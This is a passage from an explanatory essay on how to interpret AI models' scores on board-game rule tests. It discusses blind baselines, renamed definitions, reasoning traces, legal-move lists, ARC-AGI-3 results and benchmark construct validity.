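| 10 | 70.3% | 50.7% | 35.1% | 0.9% |

The Gemini models made more errors in longer games, as one would expect if each move adds a chance of a mistake. GPT-OSS didn't show this pattern. It had trouble from the first move, because in this task the model also has to work out the starting position from the definition. In Connect 4, it gave the right next position every time when it received the current one, but only 5% of the time after a single move from the start, which difficulty tracking long games can't explain.

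Llama's scores depended largely on whether the number of moves played was odd or even. It scored between 9% and 13% after an odd number of moves and about 1% after an even number. In Connect 4 it got 90% of positions right after three moves, 95% after five and 60% after seven, but none after four or ten. It also got none right after one move, which is an exception to the pattern. The pattern is probably because Llama always reported that the second player was next to move, which is correct only after an odd number of moves. The researchers suggest more broadly that weaker models may rely on spurious correlations or chance.

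The partial scores support this explanation. After four moves in Connect 4, the position consists of four discs and a record of whose turn it is. If one of these five facts is wrong, the model's answer and the right answer share four of the six facts that appear in either, which gives a score of 4/6, or 0.667, the same as Llama's average. In a large version of tic-tac-toe, ten correct marks and a wrong record of whose turn it is give 10/12, or 0.833, which was also Llama's average after ten moves.

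So Llama seems to have tracked the discs in these games but used a shortcut to work out whose turn it was. An experimenter who tested only five-move games would have missed the shortcut and concluded that Llama was better at Connect 4 than GPT-OSS, by 95% to 60%.

### The rules as written or the rules one would expect?

Some answers were wrong because the models assumed sensible rules that the prompt had left out. The definition of a trading game called Farmers omitted two common-sense rules about what happens to a player's other goods after the player buys or grows something. The models filled in these rules without saying so during the tests, but Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the omission when the researchers asked whether the definition contained mistakes.

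Small versions of checkers show a similar problem. The starting position includes facts about the white squares, but no rule carries them forward, so the simulator drops them after the first move. The models often kept them. In the smallest version, Gemini 2.5 Pro always gave the right next position when given the current one, but it never gave an exact answer when it had to follow up to seven moves from the start. The extra facts are formally wrong, but the movement rules use only the black squares, so the model's position and the simulator's would allow the same moves. The tests of Vafa and colleagues would count them as the same position.

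Other low scores came from formatting errors. In a game called Battlebrushes, Gemini 2.5 Pro repeatedly used the wrong brackets even when it had all the facts right. It scored 5% after two moves and 90% after ten, so its scores are not a sensible measure of how well it tracked the position.

There were also real violations in Battlebrushes, where the Gemini models sometimes moved pieces diagonally even though the rules allow only moves up, down, left or right. Both models listed the legal moves perfectly when given the position, so the diagonal moves must have come from the task in which they chose their own moves and tracked the results. A model can break a rule during play even if it applies that rule correctly when asked about it directly.

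### What happens when the words change?

A model that learned chess in training may seem to follow a definition of chess that it has barely used. To test this, Świechowski and colleagues replaced the names in the definitions with random strings, numbered placeholders such as "term12", or unrelated words, so that "opponent" became "calmcompass". They left the logical structure unchanged. The table shows how often the models gave the exact position after five moves.

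| Names in the definition | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-OSS 120B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 73.4% | 59.1% | 38.9% | 13.3% |
| Random strings | 64.3% | 41.1% | 7.9% | 5.9% |
| Numbered placeholders | 58.3% | 42.7% | 8.3% | 1.0% |
| Unrelated words | 52.3% | 31.3% | 1.4% | 0.1% |

The researchers call the decline mild. That is fair for Gemini 2.5 Pro with random strings, where the nine-point drop was not statistically significant, but not for GPT-OSS, which lost more than three-quarters of its score in every version.

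The models divided in the same way on Connect 4. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 100% with the original names, random strings and placeholders, and 90% with unrelated words. When the names were replaced, GPT-OSS fell from 60% to 5% or less, and Llama from 95% to 5% or less. Gemini's results are good evidence that it could work from the definition, since it could no longer rely on familiar names. But this ability varied by game, and in Othello its score fell from 75% with the original names to 65% with random strings and 5% with unrelated words.

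A model's score could fall after renaming even if it had not been remembering the game. The researchers also replaced constants. If these included the coordinates, the model could no longer use its knowledge that 3 comes after 2 and had to look up the order in the definition. Unfamiliar strings may also be harder to copy, and a single copying error makes the answer wrong. Renaming therefore tests whether a model can work without familiar cues, but it doesn't show which cues the model normally uses.

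The gap between Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores with original names and with placeholders grew from 8.9 points after one move to 18.1 after ten. Familiar names seem to matter more when the model has to track more moves.

### Does written reasoning use the rules?

Models that reason before they move often describe play several turns ahead, which requires them to apply the rules repeatedly. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined whether this lookahead affects the move a model chooses. In the study, 27 models played a game with the same aim as Connect 4, but on a 4×9 board where a piece can go on any empty square. The prompt stated the rules and gave the current board.

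The researchers analysed 9,696 reasoning traces from the 14 models whose full reasoning they could read. Another language model extracted from each trace the moves the player considered and the replies it expected. The researchers then compared several formulas for predicting the player's final move. For every model they analysed, a formula that used only the board after the player's own next move predicted the final move better than one that used all the positions further ahead.

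They also edited the reasoning of three models and had each choose again. The choice changed in 32% to 60% of cases when they removed the final decision and everything about the chosen move, but in only 2.5% to 4.5% when they put back just the discussion of that move and its immediate effects. Restoring the deeper lookahead as well made almost no further difference.

If a model correctly describes future positions, that is therefore only weak evidence that it used them to choose its move, just as being able to read the board from inside a chess network is weak evidence that the network uses it. Chen and colleagues suggest that ignoring distant positions may be sensible if the model's predictions become less reliable further ahead. The Gemini models' scores fell in longer games, which fits this suggestion, although the two studies used different games and mostly different tasks.

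### When the prompt lists the legal moves

Some tests give the model a list of the legal moves. Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning*, trained small language models on examples from strong game-playing programs for Connect 4 and three other games. Each prompt for choosing a move contained the rules, the board, the player to move and the legal moves, which in Connect 4 are the open columns. A program that copied the first move on the list would get a perfect legal-move score without reading the rules or the board.

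The researchers tested the models on 15 other games, again listing the legal moves in the prompt. Before training, the legal-move scores ranged from 65% for Qwen3-4B-Base to 100% for Qwen3-8B with reasoning switched on. Because the legal moves were provided, these scores mainly measure whether a model could pick one from the list and write it in the required format.

Low scores are just as hard to interpret. After Qwen3-8B was trained to reproduce worked examples, its score with reasoning switched on fell from 100% to 30.6%. The legal moves were still in the prompt, so the model didn't need to remember the rules to find one. Formatting errors also count against the score, so the training may only have disrupted how the model gave its answers.

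A model's win rate can rise while its legal-move score falls. With reasoning switched off, another kind of training raised Qwen3-8B's win rate from 45% to 55% but lowered its legal-move score from 95% to 85%.

Molfetta and colleagues also trained the models on questions that would make more informative tests: what is on a square, whether a move is legal, how many legal moves there are, which moves are legal, and what the board looks like after a move. To test knowledge of the rules with these questions, an experimenter would have to leave the list of legal moves out of the prompt.

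Letting a model retry after an illegal move can also inflate its score. Suppose three of the seven columns in Connect 4 are full, and a player ignores the board and picks columns at random, never repeating a rejected one. Its first pick is legal 57% of the time. With three attempts it finds a legal move 97% of the time, and with four it always does. Only the score on first attempts shows how often the model chose a legal move without feedback from the referee.

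### Rules that the player must discover

Scores from 2024 and 2025 can quickly become out of date. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, has interactive environments whose rules players must discover by playing. People can solve all of them. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the best AI system at the benchmark's release in March, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. The foundation's page *Claude Opus 5* reports that this newer model had reached 30.16% by July. In September, the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the model had scored 62.7%.

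These gains are strong evidence that recent systems have become much better at learning how an unfamiliar environment works and acting on what they learn, since recalling a rulebook or copying from a list of legal moves could not have produced them alone. It would therefore be a mistake to assume that current models still have the weaknesses that GPT-4 showed on seating puzzles or Gemini 2.5 Pro showed in chess.

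However, the scores don't show how completely a system has learned the rules. A player can solve an environment after learning only the rules needed for one successful route, just as a Connect 4 player can finish a game without finding out what happens when a column is full. Solving an environment also doesn't test whether the system would treat a position the same way regardless of how it was reached.

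The score also depends on the harness, the software that connects a model to the environment and manages what it sees. The foundation treats its standard harness, which produced the 62.7%, as the fair basis for comparing models. On the same day, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with a different harness that used OpenAI's features for managing context, the model's available record of earlier steps. Part of the difficulty therefore seems to be keeping useful information from earlier play, so failing on the standard harness doesn't necessarily mean that a model couldn't work out the rules.

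## What can be claimed from a high legal-move score?

A high legal-move score shows that a model usually picks a legal move in positions like those on the test. People often want to claim more, for example that the model knows the rules or that it will be reliable in a new setting. The table lists five claims, from weakest to strongest, with the evidence each one needs. The last column applies each claim to the taxi network trained on random walks, which has results for all five.

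| Claim | Evidence needed | Taxi network trained on random walks |
|---|---|---|
| It makes legal moves on data like its training data | Legal-move score on new records of the same kind, next to a blind baseline | Yes: nearly 100% of next turns were legal, against about 27% for a random direction |
| It makes legal moves anywhere | A proof or a check of every legal sequence; one illegal move refutes the claim | No: it made an illegal move on 25.6% of rides with adversarial detours |
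| It recognises equal positions | Compression and distinction tests, with the cutoff stated | Partly: 0.50 on compression, 0.99 and 1.00 on distinction, at a 1% cutoff |
| It represents the rules | A probe, plus edits after which the moves change as the rules require | Unsettled: a probe reads the current intersection, but strengthening that signal prevents only some failures |
| It will act reliably on a changed task | Tests on that task | Up to a point: 97% of routes were valid with half the turns replaced at random, 51% with three-quarters replaced adversarially |

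The second and fourth results come from the reanalysis by Beckmann and colleagues, and the others from the original tests by Vafa and colleagues.

A model can satisfy a later claim and fail an earlier one. This network sometimes makes illegal moves but still handles many changes to its routes. In Connect 4, a model that plays the leftmost open column after some move orders and the rightmost after others always moves legally, but it can play differently in the same position. The predictor that counted discs correctly but used one row too many treated identical positions alike but allowed illegal moves in full columns. An experimenter therefore has to test each claim separately.

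The second claim usually needs a proof, because there are too many legal sequences to check one by one. Nobody has given such a proof for the trained networks in these studies.

### How many games have no illegal move?

If each move is legal with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of making n moves without an illegal one is pⁿ. Over 40 moves, a player with a legal-move score of 99% would finish 67% of games without an illegal move, and a player with a score of 99.9% would finish 96%. Finishing 99% of games this way would require a score of about 99.975%.

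Rounding can hide differences of this size. Vafa and colleagues report a next-turn score of 1.00 for all three trained taxi networks, but a footnote adds that none was perfect. The network trained on noisy shortest paths produced valid routes 96% of the time, and its training routes average about 52 turns. An error rate of 0.08% per turn would be enough to explain the 4% of routes that were invalid, and the resulting score of 0.9992 rounds to 1.00.

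The calculation assumes that errors are equally likely in every game, which is false if the model makes most of them in unfamiliar positions. Suppose 90% of games stay close to the training data and the model makes no illegal moves in them, but one move in ten is illegal in the rest. Its average score is still 99%. It completes just over 90% of all games without an illegal move, but only 1.5% of the unfamiliar ones.

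Without assuming that errors are independent, we can't tell from the average how many games are error-free. A score of 99% over 40-move games means an average of 0.4 errors per game. If no game has more than one error, 60% of games have none. If every error falls in a game where all 40 predictions are wrong, 99% of games have none. The 67% estimate, which assumes independence, is near the bottom of this range, so it may be too low for ordinary games. It may be far too high for someone whose games are all unfamiliar.

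Real models make more errors in some positions than in others. For example, when the chess network Allie was in check in positions from random games, its top move was legal only 96.6% of the time. At that rate, Allie would have about a 16% chance of making at least one illegal move in a game where it was checked five times. It would therefore be much less reliable against an opponent who gives check often than its average score suggests.

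### How to report a score of 99.2%

Suppose researchers train a network on records of ordinary six-row Connect 4 games between experienced players, none longer than 36 moves. They test it on the 30,000 positions in 1,000 new games from the same source, and it picks a legal column in 99.2% of them, making 240 errors. This invented example shows why a report should include six other measurements.

Suppose 4,000 of the positions have at least one full column, averaging 1.4 each. Guessing uniformly at random would then produce 800 illegal moves, so the blind baseline is 97.3%. The network makes 70% fewer errors, so its corrected score is 0.70. On those 4,000 positions alone, the network scores 94% and random guessing scores 80%, but the corrected score is the same because neither could make an illegal move in the other positions.

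A predictor that ignores the relevant input may still score higher than a uniform guess. In *One Perturbation Is Not Enough*, Khanbayov, Sohail and colleagues (2026) calculated the highest score such a model could get on their test, which required reading a ruler in a video of a falling droplet. They labelled the ruler correctly in a third of cases, halved its scale in another third and doubled it in the rest. A model that ignores the ruler can be right in at most one of the three conditions, so its score can't exceed 1/3. The three models they tested scored at or near zero, because each usually reported one of a few round values that never matched the ruler.

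In Connect 4, the best predictor that ignores the board always picks the column that is least often full. Experienced players tend to fill the centre early, so always picking an edge column should score higher than guessing uniformly. If column 7 is full in only 450 of the 30,000 positions, always picking it scores 98.5%, and the network's corrected score against this baseline falls to 0.47.

Suppose a network scores 99.2% on 1,000 games of 30 moves each, which means 240 illegal predictions. If the errors were independent, about 79% of the games would contain none. If 88% contain none, because the errors fall in only 120 games, the errors are clustered, and the researchers should look for what those games have in common. They should also let the network play complete games, since its own moves may lead to positions that experienced players avoid.

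The researchers also test the network on games of random legal moves, which can include combinations of full and empty columns that are rare in its training games between experienced players. Suppose it scores 97% where a uniform guess scores 93%. Its corrected score is 0.57, compared with 0.70 on familiar games, also corrected for uniform guessing. The raw scores alone would not show whether the network did worse or the test was harder, because random games may have more full columns.

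The training games stop at 36 moves, but a full board takes 42. As with the chess networks, length alone could make the network fail, but in Connect 4 a longer game also means a fuller board. The researchers can partly separate the two causes by comparing positions with five full columns after 32 moves to positions with five full columns after 38. If the network does well on the first set and badly on the second, length is the more likely cause.

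**Equal and different positions.** Swapping two of a player's moves in different columns often gives the same board, so the network should allow the same columns after either order. A guesser that ignores the board also passes this check, so the researchers also need pairs of boards where the right answer changes, such as one with five discs in column 7 and one with six. Because strong players avoid many legal moves, the best pairs are those where the sixth disc would win the game, so that the network should choose that column whenever it has room.

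Khanbayov and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for models whose numerical answers scale as powers of their inputs. A tester needs at least n independent changes to the inputs to show that such a model uses all n of them, and making one change larger can't replace a missing one. The reason for using more than one kind of change also applies to board games, though the theorem doesn't cover them directly. Without the second check, the least-used-column predictor would pass everything on this list, because it treats equal positions alike and always moves legally, even when an adversary chooses the positions.

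The researchers should play the network against a program that looks for illegal replies, and report the result next to that of a random opponent. A deep search is feasible in Connect 4. The program has at most seven moves per turn, so if the network always gives the same reply to the same sequence, searching five of the program's turns ahead means checking at most 16,807 lines. At 30 moves per turn, as in a typical chess position, it would mean checking about 24 million. Finding no illegal replies wouldn't prove that the network never makes them, because players could fill the board in about 1.4 × 10³¹ orders if they ignored wins.

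The full procedure may be too much work for a small study, but the blind baseline and the score on positions with a full column take almost no work and change the interpretation most. Reporting the result as "94% legal when a column is full, against 80% for a blind guess" makes a more modest claim than reporting "99.2% legal" from the same test, which suggests that the model comes close to knowing the rule.

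### Answers that don't need the question

Language researchers found a similar problem in natural language inference, a task in which a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, trained a network that was given only the hypothesis. This should have left it with little useful information, because the task is about the relationship between the sentences.

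On the Stanford Natural Language Inference dataset (SNLI), the network was right 69.0% of the time, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. It beat that baseline on six of the ten datasets tested. On one of them it scored 86.6%, higher than the best published result of 80.6% from a model that could read both sentences. Two other groups working at the same time reported similar results on three of the datasets.

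SNLI's creators had shown workers a photo caption and asked them to write one hypothesis for each label. This seems to have left clues in the wording. Poliak and colleagues measured how strongly individual words predict a label,

p(label | word) = sentences with the word and the label / sentences with the word,

and found many SNLI sentences with at least one highly predictive word.

The choice of baseline changes how impressive later results look. The best model at the time scored 89.3% on SNLI, which gives a corrected score of 0.84 against always guessing the most common label but 0.65 against the hypothesis-only network. As in Connect 4, a predictor can get many answers right without seeing the information the test is about.

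The causes differ, however. A blind guess works in Connect 4 because most moves are legal. The hypothesis-only network worked because of clues in how people had written the examples, and new examples could remove those clues without changing the task. The blind score in Connect 4 can also be worked out with arithmetic, while Poliak and colleagues had to train a network to find the hypothesis-only score.

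A baseline without training can miss such clues. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) reports how a text-only model answered questions about images without access to them. Before training, it scored 25.5% on the multiple-choice questions in VSI-Bench and 24.2% on MMStar, both close to the 25% expected from guessing on MMStar. After training on other questions from the same benchmark, it gained 13.6 points on VSI-Bench but only 5.4 on MMStar. VSI-Bench contained far more patterns that a model could learn without the images, which the scores before training didn't show.

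Current tests still have this problem. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) reports that the model Gemma4-31B scored 100% without images on a multiple-choice task about volume with a fixed layout. On some other tasks, removing the images lowered models' scores by up to 60 points. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) gives a more reassuring example, in which the model tested scored 53.6% with the images and 6.6% without them. The model passed 67 of the 522 tasks at least once in three attempts without images, but passed only four all three times, as one would expect if most of these successes were lucky guesses.

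A high blind score isn't always a sign of a shortcut. Suppose the possible answers to a hidden question are a soda can, Styrofoam plates, motor oil and medicine. A model might choose the can because it is the only drink, or it might work out that the question is about recycling and answer it correctly. *BenchMarker* (2026) tries to separate the two cases by asking models to guess the missing question, and flags a shortcut only when they answer correctly but guess the question wrongly. Poliak and colleagues make a similar allowance for hypotheses that a model can judge from general knowledge of the world. Neither exception applies to the Connect 4 guesser, because it infers nothing about the board.

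### Does the test measure what its name promises?

Psychologists call this question construct validity. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) define it for AI benchmarks as how well a score supports claims about the ability or property the test is meant to measure. With 29 expert reviewers, they examined 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the papers gave evidence that the benchmark was valid, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Most papers defined what they were measuring, but almost half of those definitions were contested.

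Their discussion of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, shows how a claim can go beyond what a test supports. They consider GSM8K generally valid as a measure of performance on such problems, but ask for more clarity when people use it as evidence of logical reasoning. The step from "picks legal moves" to "knows the rules" is similar. A good test should also give different results for things that differ, which psychologists call discriminant validity. The next-turn score hardly differed between the taxi networks, so it failed this requirement.

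Most benchmark designers have no rulebook to determine which answers are correct. If a legal-move score can mislead even in Connect 4, where the rules are known, we should be more careful with scores for abilities that are harder to define, such as reasoning.

More ordinary legal-move tests would not solve the problem, because the least-used-column predictor would score 100% on a hundred of them as easily as on one. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) suggests that many separate measurements should give a better estimate of an ability even if each one is flawed, but this works when the flaws are unrelated. Kearns found a related problem when analysing many benchmarks together. Standard statistical methods extracted a dominant "ability" that appeared to be largely a stand-in for model size, so Kearns built model size into the analysis separately.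 The equivalent remedy in games is to add a different kind of test.

### Claiming too much or too little

People most often claim too much by treating success on familiar data as understanding, or as a guarantee of safe behaviour elsewhere. If a safety rule forbids something that a model would rarely do anyway, the model can comply with the rule on nearly every ordinary request without having learned it. The requests where the rule makes a difference are like Connect 4 positions with a full column. Safety is also harder to define than legality. Bean and colleagues found that benchmarks for alignment (how well a model's behaviour fits human intentions and values) often measure things with contested definitions, such as harmlessness.

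People also credit language models with too little understanding. The failures of small networks trained on a single domain and the seating-puzzle results for older models don't show that every language model fails the same way. MIT's headline that generative AI lacks a coherent understanding of the world therefore went well beyond what the experiments showed.

One forced error also doesn't prove that a model knows nothing about the rules. None of the chess networks that Balogh and Jelasity tested is sound, but the Lichess network made so few errors in ordinary games that it must have learned a great deal about how the pieces move. Tournament chess players are sometimes penalized for illegal moves, and people still assume they know how to play.

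Low scores can mislead for other reasons. A single low score is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability, because it may come from the format of the answers. A careful search that finds nothing is some evidence, so the argument cited by Khanbayov and colleagues, that failing to find an ability is not evidence of its absence, is too strong. Bean and colleagues recommend testing formatting separately and allowing retries to distinguish formatting ability from ability on the task. In a legal-move test, the experimenter should allow a retry only when the answer is unreadable, not when the move is illegal.

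### Do the rules matter if the model works?

A reliable model may be good enough for many uses even if it hasn't learned the rules. Vafa and colleagues raise this objection to their own work. Someone who wants directions between two points in Manhattan cares about arriving, and the shortest-paths network usually found the best route. In Connect 4, an engineer could add a few lines of code that block full columns, and the combined program would never make an illegal move, however little the network had learned.

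They reply that tasks change. The shortest-paths network failed on most routes after a few detours, although the streets were the same. The random-walk network supports the objection better, since it handled quite large changes without meeting the strict definition of having the map. A model may therefore not need exact rules to cope with a moderate change. But an engineer who knows only a network's score on ordinary routes can't tell which of the two they have.

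A check for illegal moves also requires someone to know the rules already. This is a more serious problem in science, where researchers may hope to learn the rules from the model. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly, explaining more than 99.99% of the variation in systems it hadn't seen. They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force between a planet and its sun, which Newton's law gives as

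F ∝ m₁m₂/r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them.

The network's force predictions were poor. When the researchers searched for a formula that described them, they got a different one for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's. One formula depended on a single mass and did not include distance. The same search method found the correct law when the researchers used it on a model that had the true masses, positions and velocities.

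The network may still have contained useful information about gravity that the further training failed to bring out. It would be an excellent tool for predicting the planets' next positions, but an astronomer who took its accuracy as a sign that it had learned the law of gravity, and used it to calculate forces, would get the wrong answers.
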